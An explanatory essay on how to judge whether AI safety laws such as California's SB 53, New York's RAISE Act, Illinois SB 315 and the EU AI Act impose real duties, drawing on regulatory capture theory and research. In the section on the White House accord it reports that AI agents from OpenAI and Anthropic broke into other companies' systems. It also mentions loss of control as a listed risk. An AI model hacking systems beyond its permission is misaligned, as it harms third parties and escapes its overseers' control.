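# How to tell whether an AI safety law imposes real obligations or only what industry already accepts

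## The question and the laws it concerns

AI safety laws aim to stop the most capable artificial intelligence systems from causing harm on a very large scale, such as an attack with a biological weapon or a system escaping its developer's control. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have each enacted one since 2024, and members of the US Congress have proposed more. Laws described this way can differ greatly in effect. One might require a company to admit an outside auditor it had always kept out, and let the state's attorney general sue if it refuses. Another might require the same company to publish a safety plan that has been on its website for two years. A governor could call either one a landmark AI safety law, but only the audit requirement would change what the company does.

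People can overestimate or underestimate what a law does. A legislature that has passed a law with little effect may think the job is done and move on, and a weak federal law could preempt, or override, stronger state laws. But anyone who dismisses every law that companies accept will also dismiss some that work.

### Three conditions

A *substantive obligation* is a legal duty that meets three conditions:

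- It requires conduct beyond the baseline, meaning beyond what the company would do if the rule did not exist.
- The conduct bears on safety.
- Someone, usually a regulator or an attorney general, can enforce the duty.

An *industry-acceptable commitment* is a rule or pledge that fails the baseline condition or the enforcement condition. Companies need not change their practices or plans, either because they already comply or because they face no consequences if they don't.

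A rule can also require new, enforceable work that has little to do with safety. Under New York's RAISE Act, large developers may not operate their most powerful models in the state until they file a statement of their ownership, business addresses and contact persons. The Future of Privacy Forum, in *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*, puts the penalty at up to $1,000 a day. This filing is better described as paperwork than as either of the two things defined above.

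The baseline is the hardest part to establish in practice. Nobody can observe what a company would have done without the law, so any judgement rests on its earlier practice and its stated plans. Brookings, in *What is California's AI safety law?*, observed that much of SB 53, the law California passed in 2025, codifies practices that major companies "already claim to follow". If those claims are true, much of the law adds nothing to the baseline, but they may not be true of every company. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies, found in 2025 that only three of seven firms reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites that result in its comparison of nine laws and frameworks. A duty to test could therefore require nothing new of three companies and new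 work from the other four, unless those four were already testing without reporting it.

The baseline also includes what companies would do in the future without the law. A company that publishes its safety plan today might prefer to stop next year, when a rival is about to overtake it. A law that looked redundant when it was signed would then begin to constrain the company. John Bailey argues similarly in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a useful overview of the California, New York and Illinois laws, that mandatory transparency is the right starting point partly because it holds developers to their safety commitments.

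Some defenders of SB 53 would say that the test is too strict, because a law can be worth having for what it teaches the government. *Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, describes the law as a way of producing evidence. Companies design their own risk practices and disclose their reasoning, government bodies check the claims, and legislators learn what a later law should require. This seems right as far as it goes, and it fits the definition better than it might appear to. The law changes a company's conduct if the company has to hand over information it would have kept to itself, but not if its disclosures repeat what was already on its website.

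### What the laws regulate

Most of these laws apply to *frontier models*. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) explains that the term refers to the few general-purpose models capable enough to create exceptional dangers, such as mass casualties. Courts need a more precise definition, so legislators use the amount of computation used to train a model. Training repeatedly adjusts a model's internal numbers to improve its outputs, and each adjustment takes arithmetic operations. California and New York both set the threshold at 10^26 operations, a one followed by 26 zeros. A company that trains such a model is a *frontier developer*, and the heavier duties apply to "large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. The EU's most demanding duties start at 10^25 operations, and its AI Office can designate smaller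 models as well.

A law's compute threshold determines whether it applies to any developer. Brookings wrote that no existing model met California's threshold, in which case some of the law's main duties would have applied to no one. CSIS, using estimates from the research group Epoch AI, counted three models above the threshold of 10^26 operations as of May 2026 (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and around fifteen more between 10^25 and 10^26. The CSIS count is more reliable because it names the models above the threshold. It is probably low by now, since developers release new models every few months and seldom publish their training compute.

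A *safety framework*, which the US statutes call a "frontier AI framework", is a developer's written plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. SB 53 requires large developers to publish one every year. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the plan must cover governance, mitigation, cybersecurity and the risks of using a model inside the company before outsiders have access to it. Because the company writes the plan itself, the strength of the obligation depends largely on how much the statute requires the plan to contain.

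*Catastrophic risk* has a narrow meaning in these laws. In SB 53 it is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, through one incident of a listed kind. The list includes expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human involvement, and a model's evasion of its developer's or user's control. A single death resulting from a chatbot's advice falls outside the definition, however careless the developer was. European rules also cover smaller harms, and CSIS notes that the EU counts one person's death or serious harm to one person as a serious incident.

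### Industry support and weak law are different things

Observers often take a company's endorsement of a law as a sign that the law imposes no real obligations. They have some reason to with SB 53, because Anthropic endorsed the final bill and, according to Brookings, said its requirements largely matched what the company already did.

Whether industry supports a law is a separate question from whether the law changes conduct. A company may welcome a costly duty because its rivals will have to bear the cost too, or because one national rule is cheaper to follow than fifty state rules. It may oppose a cheap duty because it fears what the legislature will add later. Theories of regulatory capture, in which an industry turns regulation toward its own interest, are attempts to explain which laws result from such calculations. There are examples of industry supporting and opposing both laws that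 change conduct and laws that don't, though some fit these categories less neatly than others.

| | Changes conduct | Changes little |
|---|---|---|
| **Industry supports it** | Illinois SB 315: OpenAI endorsed the framework that the three state laws share, and Illinois adds compulsory outside audits. | SB 53, for Anthropic: the company endorsed the law and already did most of what it requires. |
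| **Industry opposes it** | SB 1047: companies fought a California bill that would have required a shutdown mechanism and yearly outside audits. | State disclosure rules, for investors who think that states should not regulate the national AI market at all. |

One caveat to the Illinois example is that OpenAI backed the emerging three-state framework as the basis of a de facto national standard, a strategy it calls "reverse federalism", according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. Supporting the framework doesn't necessarily mean OpenAI wanted the audit clause, which advocates had failed to get into either the California or the New York law. The package still had substance despite OpenAI's support. When Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill, he complained that many in Washington were "captive to special interests", even though one of the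 largest AI companies had praised the bill's template (Dougherty 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*).

Opposition to a law with little effect is harder to illustrate. Writing for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) argued in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* that Congress should govern the national AI market while states police harmful uses within their borders. They cited proposals in California and New York. This objection concerns who may legislate, so it applies to a state law however easy the law is to obey. The example is imperfect because New York's bill at the time still banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which could have changed conduct considerably.

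Industry support for a law and the weakness of its obligations are related. CSIS found that the most demanding state bills had failed, while more modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. This may be because companies can block bills they dislike. CSIS puts more weight on another explanation, that the texts became similar because the same few companies, academics and civil society groups helped shape nearly all of them between 2023 and 2025. Both may be true. Either way, industry support is a reason to examine a law's clauses more closely, but it isn't enough to conclude that the law is weak.

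### Nine instruments and their status

The table lists the laws, bills and pledges in order of date, with their position in December 2026.

| Date | Instrument | What it is | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | White House commitments | Promises by seven AI companies to the Biden administration, including safety testing before release | Voluntary; no statute backs them |
| August 2024 | EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models | Evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reporting and cybersecurity for the most powerful models | In force; duties began in August 2025 and the Commission's enforcement powers in August 2026 |
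| September 2024 | California SB 1047 | Shutdown capability, safeguards before training, yearly outside audits | Dead; Governor Newsom vetoed it |
| September 2025 | California SB 53 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports, whistleblower protection | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| December 2025 | New York RAISE Act | Close to SB 53, with faster incident reports and no whistleblower protection | Enacted; takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
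| July 2026 | Illinois SB 315 | Close to SB 53, with compulsory outside audits | Enacted |
| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Federal bill on transparency, audits and incident reports | Not enacted |
| September 2026 | White House accord | Pledge by AI companies to use independent auditors and internal controls | Voluntary |
| October 2026 | Anthropic's draft bill | Federal proposal that the company circulated to lawmakers | Draft; Anthropic has said it will revise it |

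Four of the nine are enacted law. The American ones are very similar, partly because Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that made the RAISE Act similar to SB 53 before it took effect. Illinois then built on both laws. Besides the audits, its law requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to any employee who uses it, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

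The accord of 29 September 2026 shows why enforcement needs its own condition. President Trump and the heads of the largest AI companies announced it at the White House. The companies agreed to work with "independent auditors" who would assess whether AI systems function as their designers intended, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). They also said they would work to keep their tools from hacking into technical systems. The audit pledge goes further than SB 53, which only requires developers to disclose whether they used an outside evaluator. But the accord is voluntary, according to CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026), so a company that abandons it and drops its auditor breaks no law.

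The accord also makes it harder to tell what developers would have done without the Illinois law. The companies promised outside audits twelve weeks after Pritzker signed the law that makes them compulsory. If the law helped to prompt the promise, its effect is larger than it looks. The Straits Times describes a different background, in which OpenAI and Anthropic had reported that their AI agents broke into other companies' systems and the administration was under growing scrutiny. If those events prompted the promise, some developers might have hired auditors anyway, and the Illinois duty adds less than it seemed to in July. It would still add a penalty for a developer that later decided against an audit.

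Neither federal proposal binds anyone yet. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July with five cosponsors from both parties, who want uniform national standards instead of differing state rules (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). By mid-September, eleven AI bills had cleared committee, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Bills that have not passed will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. In the next Congress, any AI legislation would have to survive a possible veto from an administration that prefers light regulation (Londono, *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, 2026).

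Anthropic's draft became public on 16 October, when Politico reported that the company had been pitching it to lawmakers. Critics attacked it at once, and Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by 20 October the company had said it would revise the text. The draft matters to the states because a federal statute that preempts their laws would replace them even if its own duties were weaker.

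## How industries come to shape the rules that govern them

Anthropic's draft is a company's open attempt to write the law that would govern it. Most industry influence is harder to see. Economists, lawyers and sociologists have studied it since the early 1970s as *regulatory capture*, in which an industry's own actions shift its regulation away from the public interest and toward the industry's. They disagree about how this happens. Some describe a trade between companies and politicians. Others describe officials who rely on companies for information, or who come to accept a company's own idea of compliance. These accounts predict different laws, so it helps to know which one a critic has in mind.

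### Regulation as something an industry buys

The classic theory comes from the economist George Stigler, whose *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) concluded that "regulation is acquired by the industry and designed and operated primarily for its benefit" (quoted in Dickinson, *Law Proofing the Future*, 2026). Many economists at the time assumed that governments regulate to protect the public from monopolies and dangerous products. A government can give an industry subsidies, fix its prices, hold back substitutes for its products and keep new competitors out. In return, companies provide campaign money and votes. One of Stigler's examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines and had not allowed a new trunk carrier to start since 1938.

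An industry tends to win because each company has more at stake than each member of the public. Suppose a rule costs each of 100 million households one dollar and gives ten companies $10 million apiece. No household will spend a day studying the rule to save a dollar, and most will never hear of it, but each company will hire lobbyists. Mancur Olson explained this asymmetry in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Dickinson expects the same in technology law, with companies like Google and Facebook shaping the rules meant to constrain them, and recommends relying on general law such as tort and contract instead. That remedy seems doubtful for a catastrophe, because the damage could far exceed what any company could pay.

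Stigler's theory has trouble explaining why industries often lose. Sam Peltzman, in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976), modelled a regulator who wants support from both the industry and its customers. Let p be the price the regulator sets, π the industry's profit, and M(p, π) the regulator's political support. Support falls as the price rises, because customers vote, and it rises with profit, because a grateful industry gives money and votes. Profit depends on the price, so π = f(p). At the price that maximises support, a small increase would gain exactly as much from the industry as it would lose among customers:

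∂M/∂p + (∂M/∂π) × f′(p) = 0

The term ∂M/∂p is negative because customers dislike higher prices, and ∂M/∂π is positive. The equation can therefore hold only if f′(p) is positive, which means profit is still rising at the price the regulator picks. A monopolist would keep raising the price until profit stopped rising. So the industry gets less profit than it wants, but more than it would get under competition, provided its support is worth something to the regulator.

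Peltzman's reasoning about prices also applies to safety rules if leniency takes the place of price. A politician who weighs companies' interests against voters' would pass a law stricter than companies want and more lenient than voters want. Such a law could impose some real obligations and still reflect the industry's influence. Legislators would probably tighten it after an accident, when more voters are paying attention.

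### Sincere supporters and self-interested ones

Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked at the Federal Trade Commission, argued in a 1983 essay on "bootleggers and Baptists" that groups with different motives can support the same law. Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales because they thought such sales were wrong, while bootleggers liked the bans because legal sellers had to close for the day. The two groups never had to meet. The Baptists gave politicians a reason they could state in public, and the bootleggers made money.

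The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, applies the "bootleggers and Baptists" story to AI, with safety advocates as the Baptists. It cites a Pew poll in which 57% of Americans rated AI's risks to society as high, while only 25% said the same of its benefits. This concern would therefore give politicians a publicly acceptable reason to regulate AI.

AI safety advocates can be right about the danger even if some company profits from their campaign, just as a ban on Sunday alcohol sales may have reduced drinking. Most laws that pass, including good ones, probably have both sincere and self-interested supporters. Yandle's story is useful mainly as a reason to read a law's details. Campaigners with moral aims may care most that a law passes, while companies have lawyers who study the definitions, thresholds and exemptions that determine who bears the cost.

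### Information and the meaning of compliance

An industry can also influence a rule without bargaining with, bribing or persuading anyone. Wendy Wagner, a law professor, described one way this happens in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (2010). When a US agency proposes a rule, anyone may send comments, and the agency must consider them. A court may strike down the final rule if the agency ignored an important comment. Because the law sets no real limit on how much a commenter can file, a company can submit thousands of pages of technical material, which agency staff have to work through for fear of a lawsuit. Groups with no engineers on staff cannot follow the argument and drop out, so the agency ends up negotiating with the only party left.

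The sociologist Lauren Edelman used the term *legal endogeneity* for the process by which regulated organizations shape what a law means after it has passed. American civil rights law banned discrimination at work without saying exactly what an employer had to do. Employers responded with anti-discrimination policies, grievance procedures and special offices. Personnel managers and lawyers spread these measures from firm to firm until they looked like what a responsible employer does. Judges then began to treat them as evidence that an employer had obeyed the law, often without asking whether they worked. Edelman and colleagues traced this deference through about a thousand federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999. Employers had in effect supplied the content of the law, although Congress had never weakened its text.

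Something similar may be happening with AI safety frameworks. Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, argue that companies' safety practices can steer regulators toward voluntary standards. Their main example is the "if-then commitment", in which a company promises extra protections if tests show that a model has reached a dangerous level of capability. Companies describe the tests as rigorous, which makes the voluntary commitment look adequate, but they also describe the science of testing as young, which makes binding law look premature. Grants and government institutes then pay for better tests, which gives the commitments more authority.

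Yew and Judge base their argument on a close reading of public documents. In 2024 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in the company's response to SB 1047 that the immaturity of AI testing was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". A year earlier, the company had written that its safety policy "will not alter current uses of Claude", its AI model. The earlier statement fits the definition of an industry-acceptable commitment well, at least for the products on sale at the time. But Yew and Judge do not measure whether any legislator changed course because of these claims, and they add that the safety practices may still work. Amodei may also have been right, because a statute that fixed a bad test in law could have done harm.

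Events since then seem to fit Edelman's account better than they fit an escape from regulation. The companies' policies did not prevent legislation, and California, New York and Illinois all made a written framework compulsory, a document that companies had invented. Companies will have defined compliance if attorneys general accept any framework that covers the listed topics, however poor, but not if they check whether the developer followed its framework and whether the promised measures reduced risk.

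### Weak rules and rules that burden rivals

People use the word "capture" for two different outcomes. A company may get rules so weak that they bind nobody, or strict rules that cost its rivals more than they cost the company. The difference matters because someone who thinks a law is too weak should want a stricter one, while someone who thinks strict rules are shutting out start-ups should want a looser one.

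To show that industry weakened a law, one would compare its text before and after companies intervened, looking for duties that disappeared or exemptions that grew. Unchanged conduct after the law took effect would be further evidence, as would an enforcement office with hardly any staff. In an example from Yew and Judge, Google asked the EU in 2021 to clarify that the AI Act would not cover open-source software, whose code anyone can use and modify. The final Act exempts many free and open-source systems, though not those in its high-risk categories. This exemption matches Google's earlier request fairly well, but showing that the request caused it would require knowing who else wanted the exemption and what persuaded the legislators.

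If a rule protected established companies from rivals, compliance would take a larger share of revenue at small firms than at large ones, and fewer firms would enter the market once the rule applied. The established companies' share prices might rise on news that the rule would pass, and their lobbyists would ask for its expensive clauses. Compliance costs would be easier to compare than share prices, which are an imprecise measure of an AI rule's effect because companies like Alphabet and Microsoft earn most of their money elsewhere.

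The state frontier laws appear to be weak barriers to entry, because their revenue threshold spares start-ups most of the heavier duties. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) warns that a fixed computing threshold will cover smaller firms as AI advances, including some that may lack the means to comply. The revenue threshold addresses much of that concern. A legal duty to monitor how people use a model would be a more plausible barrier. Ball points out that developers often cannot monitor the use of models that anyone can download, so a duty that is routine for a company running its model on its own servers could perhaps be impossible for a rival that releases its model for download.

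The two outcomes can also occur together. A former congressional staffer interviewed for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) suggested that large companies may want to write their existing practices into law, which would spare them new spending on compliance and force competitors to meet the same standard. Such a rule is an industry-acceptable commitment for the leading company but a substantive obligation for a careless competitor, and the public may well gain from it. An assessment of a law therefore has to name the companies whose conduct the law is meant to change.

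### What it takes to show capture

Regulatory capture is much easier to allege than to prove. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, who edited *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), were dissatisfied with studies that inferred capture from any rule an industry liked. Carpenter proposed a stricter standard in the same book. Under it, someone alleging capture should first state what the public interest requires, specifically enough for others to dispute it. They should then show that policy moved away from that interest and toward the industry's, and that the industry intended the shift and took action that could plausibly have caused it.

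Industry support for a law does not by itself show capture, only that a company prefers the law to the alternatives it expects. The company may also want what the public wants, as DuPont arguably did when it began to support the Montreal Protocol on ozone-destroying chemicals. Illinois added audits to the framework OpenAI had endorsed, a shift toward stricter oversight, so the endorsement is not evidence of capture in that case.

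SB 53 is harder to judge. Its goal of preventing catastrophes is a reasonable statement of the public interest, and it is narrower than SB 1047, which companies had fought in public. But Governor Newsom had his own reasons for vetoing SB 1047, and he convened an expert group whose advice also shaped SB 53. A critic would have to separate the companies' influence from that of Newsom and the experts. Some people who worry about AI risk thought SB 1047 was badly designed, so the critic would also have to argue that the dropped provisions served the public.

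The public interest is itself hard to define. Wei and colleagues asked interviewees what regulation of general-purpose AI should achieve and collected 14 different goals. Preventing harm came up in 15 of 17 interviews, but some interviewees mentioned innovation, competitiveness or legal certainty. Someone who cares mainly about growth could therefore see a rule that speeds up the release of models as good policy, while someone who cares mainly about safety could see it as capture.

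Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong from weak capture. Under strong capture, the public would be better off with no regulation or with a replacement. Under weak capture, industry influence makes regulation less useful, but the public still benefits from it. The fact that companies shaped a law therefore justifies repealing it only if the capture is strong, and most of the evidence people cite for AI would support weak capture at best.

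The standard works well for a clause that appears in one draft and is missing from the next, but badly when companies influence which ideas anyone considers, because a proposal that nobody made leaves no record. A legislature could have been under heavy industry influence for years and still not count as captured. So a failure to prove capture is weak evidence that a law is independent of industry. It is also little evidence that the law changes conduct, because a tired or badly advised legislature can write an empty law with no help from companies.

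### What researchers have found about AI policy

Wei and colleagues made an early attempt to find out how companies influence AI policy in the United States. In January and February 2024, they held 17 interviews with congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks and advocacy groups, including a few in Europe. They did not contact anyone who worked at the time for a company developing general-purpose AI models. They showed each interviewee a list of possible channels of influence and asked which mattered most.

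| Channel of influence | What it means | Interviews that named it (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems and solutions officials consider | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying, private meetings and briefings | 13 |
| Academic capture | Shaping research through funding and computing resources | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding facts or releasing them selectively | 9 |
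| Status | Officials' deference to technical experts and prominent executives | 7 |
| Media capture | Influencing officials through press coverage | 7 |
| Information overload | Flooding officials with more material than they can assess | 1 |

The low figure for information overload suggests that Wagner's mechanism was not the main one in AI policy at the time. Companies gained more by withholding information, such as the contents of their training data. Several interviewees thought companies set the agenda by announcing their own safety policies, which legislators then used as a starting point. The former congressional staffer added that companies like to argue over technical details because they know more about them than anyone in government.

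Most of the interviewees worried about weak regulation or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, and two of these were sceptical. One said that developers did not yet have a profitable AI business to protect, but that argument is much weaker now that leading developers earn billions of dollars a year. The other said that legal barriers hardly matter when a single training run costs a billion dollars, which still seems a strong argument.

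Wei and colleagues reported that most of their interviewees did not think US policy was captured at that stage. They noted that companies that support regulation in public are often much less supportive in private, which is another reason to treat an endorsement with care. The study records the opinions of a small group before any American frontier law existed, and the researchers could not check whether the channels of influence that interviewees named had changed a particular rule.

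A much larger study, *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026), examines public comments from companies and others on 40 AI-related proposals and requests for information from ten federal agencies. The researchers removed short comments, duplicates and mass campaigns, which left 2,664 comments. They used language models to extract each comment's citations, then compared types of commenter with statistical models that adjusted for comment length.

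Tran and colleagues found that businesses cited less evidence in their comments than universities and civil society groups did, which suggests that companies do not dominate the process through superior evidence. A business comment of typical length contained about four citations, and a university comment nearly ten. Civil society groups cited more than twice as much as businesses, and universities cited research articles roughly eight times as often as businesses did. Trade associations, which often represent the same businesses, cited legal sources more than three times as often as the businesses themselves. The researchers suggest that companies speak from experience and leave the legal argument to their associations.

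The researchers also looked at how often commenters cited their own organisation's work. Thirty-eight commenters produced 55% of these citations. Only ten of those commenters were businesses, and 13 were civil society groups. The researchers conclude that there is little support for the idea that public comments alone give industry control through information.

That conclusion is fair for citations but doesn't settle much about Wagner's theory. Her theory is about the effect of sheer volume, but the statistical models hold the length of comments constant. The researchers also left out supplementary attachments, where a company might put its bulkiest material. More importantly, they had no data on outcomes, because many of the proposals never led to a rule. They cite Alexander Love's analysis of 854 federal rules, in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change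 to the binding text. An agency may answer a company's comment at length mainly to protect itself in court. Companies can also exert influence through lobbying and testimony to Congress, which a study of comments doesn't cover.

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) listed 27 capture mechanisms and searched for them in 100 news articles, 75 from Reuters and 25 from a collection compiled by experts. They found 249 instances. The most common justification was the claim that regulation stifles innovation, which appeared in 16% of the articles. They call on policymakers and the public to treat capture by AI companies and governments as an emergency.

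The study is better read as a catalogue of tactics. Its count is a poor guide to the extent of capture, which Birhane and colleagues say they did not set out to measure. The results depend heavily on the choice of articles. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the experts' collection but in only 3% of the Reuters articles. Two people labelled each article independently, and in 35 of the 100 cases they had no mechanism in common until they met to resolve their differences. The list is also broader than Carpenter's standard because it includes disregard for existing laws, such as breaches of copyright, which need not involve any influence over a regulator.

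Metcalf (2025), in *AI safety and regulatory capture*, treats capture as a matter of justice, defining it as the use of regulation by powerful organisations to enrich themselves unjustly. Metcalf argues that AI safety has enormous potential for capture and explores the harms that captured safety rules would probably cause, but offers no test for whether a particular law is captured. None of these studies traces a specific clause of an AI safety law from a company's request to the final text. Such a trace would be the most useful evidence of whether industry had emptied a law of content.

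### Would an AI regulator be captured too?

Ball argues that a central AI regulator would itself be open to capture, though many people who fear industry influence want a strong, independent agency. Frontier AI is technically complex and companies know far more about it than officials do, so officials would find it hard not to defer to them. Regular contact between the two sides can be enough to produce capture, even without corruption.

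Ball worries at least as much about other industries. Advanced AI threatens the income of lawyers, doctors, teachers, media companies and financial firms, and some of these groups are among the most powerful in American politics. A single agency with authority over AI would give them all one place to apply pressure. They might ask, for example, that a licensed professional review any AI output that competes with professional work. Such a rule could look like a safety measure while mainly protecting incomes. This is capture in Stigler's sense, except that the regulated industry isn't the one doing the capturing. Ball thinks elected legislators should settle these conflicts publicly.

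Ball proposes having several private bodies compete to certify developers, rather than relying on a central agency. The government would authorise and oversee these bodies. Developers who chose to take part would gain protection from some lawsuits over their customers' misuse of AI. The FRONTIER Act's independent verification organisations are a related idea. Competition might prevent any one interest group from controlling the rules, but private regulators need customers, and a lenient regulator may attract more of them.

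Ball builds on Hadfield and Clark's *Regulatory Markets* (2023), which acknowledges that private regulators selling their services to AI companies might help those companies cheat on the government's goals. Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, so this concession comes partly from inside the industry. Hadfield and Clark reply that a government could more easily watch five or ten regulators than a thousand companies, and could compare the information each regulator provided. The government would still need money and expertise to do so. Ball's case against a central agency is therefore strongest as a warning about design, since private certification also depends on a public body that companies could try to influence.

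Critics on opposite sides of the debate now allege regulatory capture. Some see a lack of binding rules as the sign of it. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* criticizes the US government for letting industry expertise lead the way, and cites the testing agreements that the government's AI Safety Institute signed with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024. The paper adds that much of the industry then fought even the narrow requirements of SB 1047.

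David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, used the term the other way round, calling Amodei's November plan for binding federal rules "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). A month earlier, critics had attacked Anthropic's draft bill for being too weak. Both complaints could be right, because they concern different texts, but they need different evidence. Wei and colleagues question whether some accusations of capture are sincere, particularly when a company makes one that seems to serve its own interests, but an accuser's motives don't show whether the accusation is true. Amodei's plan would let the government block risky training, including Anthropic's own, so Sacks's charge needs some reason to think that this power would restrict Anthropic's rivals more than Anthropic.

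## What the legal text requires a developer to do

Anyone can check the clauses of a law that create duties, powers and penalties (its operative text) without first establishing who influenced the law. The most informative detail is who decides how safe a model has to be, which may be the developer, a legislature, an agency, a court or, under some laws, nobody.

### Five kinds of duty

| Duty | Who sets the standard | Example |
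|---|---|---|
| Disclose | Nobody; the developer reports what it does | SB 53's reports on new models |
| Follow your own plan | The developer, in a plan it can revise | SB 53's safety framework |
| Meet a regulator's minimum | A legislature or agency, in advance | SB 1047's shutdown capability |
| Achieve a safety outcome or withhold release | The legislature in general terms, then a court or agency in each case | The original RAISE Act's ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk |
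| Obtain approval first | An agency, before release | American drug approval |

Suppose a developer's tests show that a new model gives a novice real help in making a dangerous virus, and that its safeguards against such requests often fail. Under a disclosure duty, the developer can publish these results and release the model anyway. If the law requires the developer to follow its own safety plan, it can release the model unless the plan forbids it. If a regulator sets minimum safeguards, the developer might have to install a particular kind of filter first. A duty to achieve a safety outcome would prohibit release if the remaining risk was unreasonable, even if the plan allowed it. Under an approval system, the developer would have to wait for an agency's permission even if it thought the model was harmless.

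The developer has less say over the standard in each successive row of the table, but the standard isn't always stricter. A careful company's own plan could demand more than a lax regulator's minimum, and an agency could approve everything companies send it.

SB 53 relies on disclosure and on the developer's own plan. Its vetoed predecessor, the California Legislature's *SB 1047*, went much further. It would have barred a developer from releasing a covered model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model would cause or materially enable a critical harm. The ban would also have covered the developer's own use of the model, except for training, reasonable evaluation and legal compliance. Before training began, the developer would have needed cybersecurity controls, a written safety protocol and the ability to shut the model down completely.

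When Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53, it contrasted the bill with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the year before. That criticism applies more to the shutdown requirement than to the release ban, which left developers free to reduce risk however they liked. The ban's weakness was that developers would have had to guess what a court would later call unreasonable, because there is no agreed way to measure the risk of a catastrophe.

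New York's legislature passed the original RAISE Act in June 2025 with a similar release ban, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) listed among the main differences from SB 53. The bill defined critical harm as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in damage, according to the National Law Review. It would also have required large developers to put safeguards in place against unreasonable risks, according to the law firm Willkie's *New York State Senate passes RAISE Act to establish reporting requirements* (2025). The bill text published by the New York State Senate required a developer to describe in detail how it would test whether a model could evade control, become more dangerous with extra computing power, or help someone build another frontier model. Governor Hochul later negotiated amendments that removed the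 release ban.

It is harder to tell whether Article 55 of the EU AI Act goes beyond what industry already accepts. The article requires providers of the most powerful models to evaluate them by state-of-the-art methods, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. Systemic risks are large-scale harms to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. A Code of Practice gives the details, and companies may sign it to show that they comply.

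The Code leaves much of the drafting to the developer. A signatory must analyse four risks in every case: cyberattacks, mass-casualty weapons, loss of control and harmful manipulation. It must also define tiers of risk, including at least one beyond its models' current capabilities, and go ahead with development, release or use only if it finds the risk acceptable. The Code does not prescribe the tiers or their safeguards, so METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, made up its own examples for its template, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025).

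But a signatory also promises a "state-of-the-art" framework, which the Code defines as going beyond best practice. A company whose tiers were far laxer than its rivals' would struggle to meet this standard, and the European Commission could challenge its framework. Article 55 seems to fall between a minimum set by the regulator and a required safety outcome, with the developer proposing most of the detail. It also applies earlier than SB 53's public reports, which are due when a model is released. Under the Commission's guidelines, as METR quotes them, the duty to assess and mitigate risk applies throughout a model's life cycle, starting with its first large training run.

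None of these four texts requires prior approval.

### What SB 53 makes a developer write and follow

The main duties in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) are in section 22757.12. A large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework that describes how it "approaches" ten topics:

1. using national and international standards and industry best practices
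2. setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities and testing against them
3. applying safeguards based on those tests
4. reviewing the tests and safeguards before release or extensive internal use
5. using third parties to assess risks and safeguards
6. updating the framework
7. protecting unreleased model weights, the numbers that anyone would need in order to run a copy of the model
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
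9. making sure, through internal governance, that staff carry all this out
10. managing catastrophic risk from the company's own use of its models

SB 53 requires a developer to describe its approach to each topic but sets no level of risk at which the developer must act. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted in July 2025 that the bill prescribed no particular standards for these plans. A developer could arguably cover the fifth topic by writing "we use outside assessors when we think it useful."

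SB 53 probably sets some minimum for what counts as a framework. It defines one as "documented technical and organizational protocols", so a page of general intentions shouldn't qualify. The law also instructs courts to interpret it liberally in favour of its purposes. Singer and colleagues write that one of the choices California faces as it begins to implement the law is how detailed the frameworks should be.

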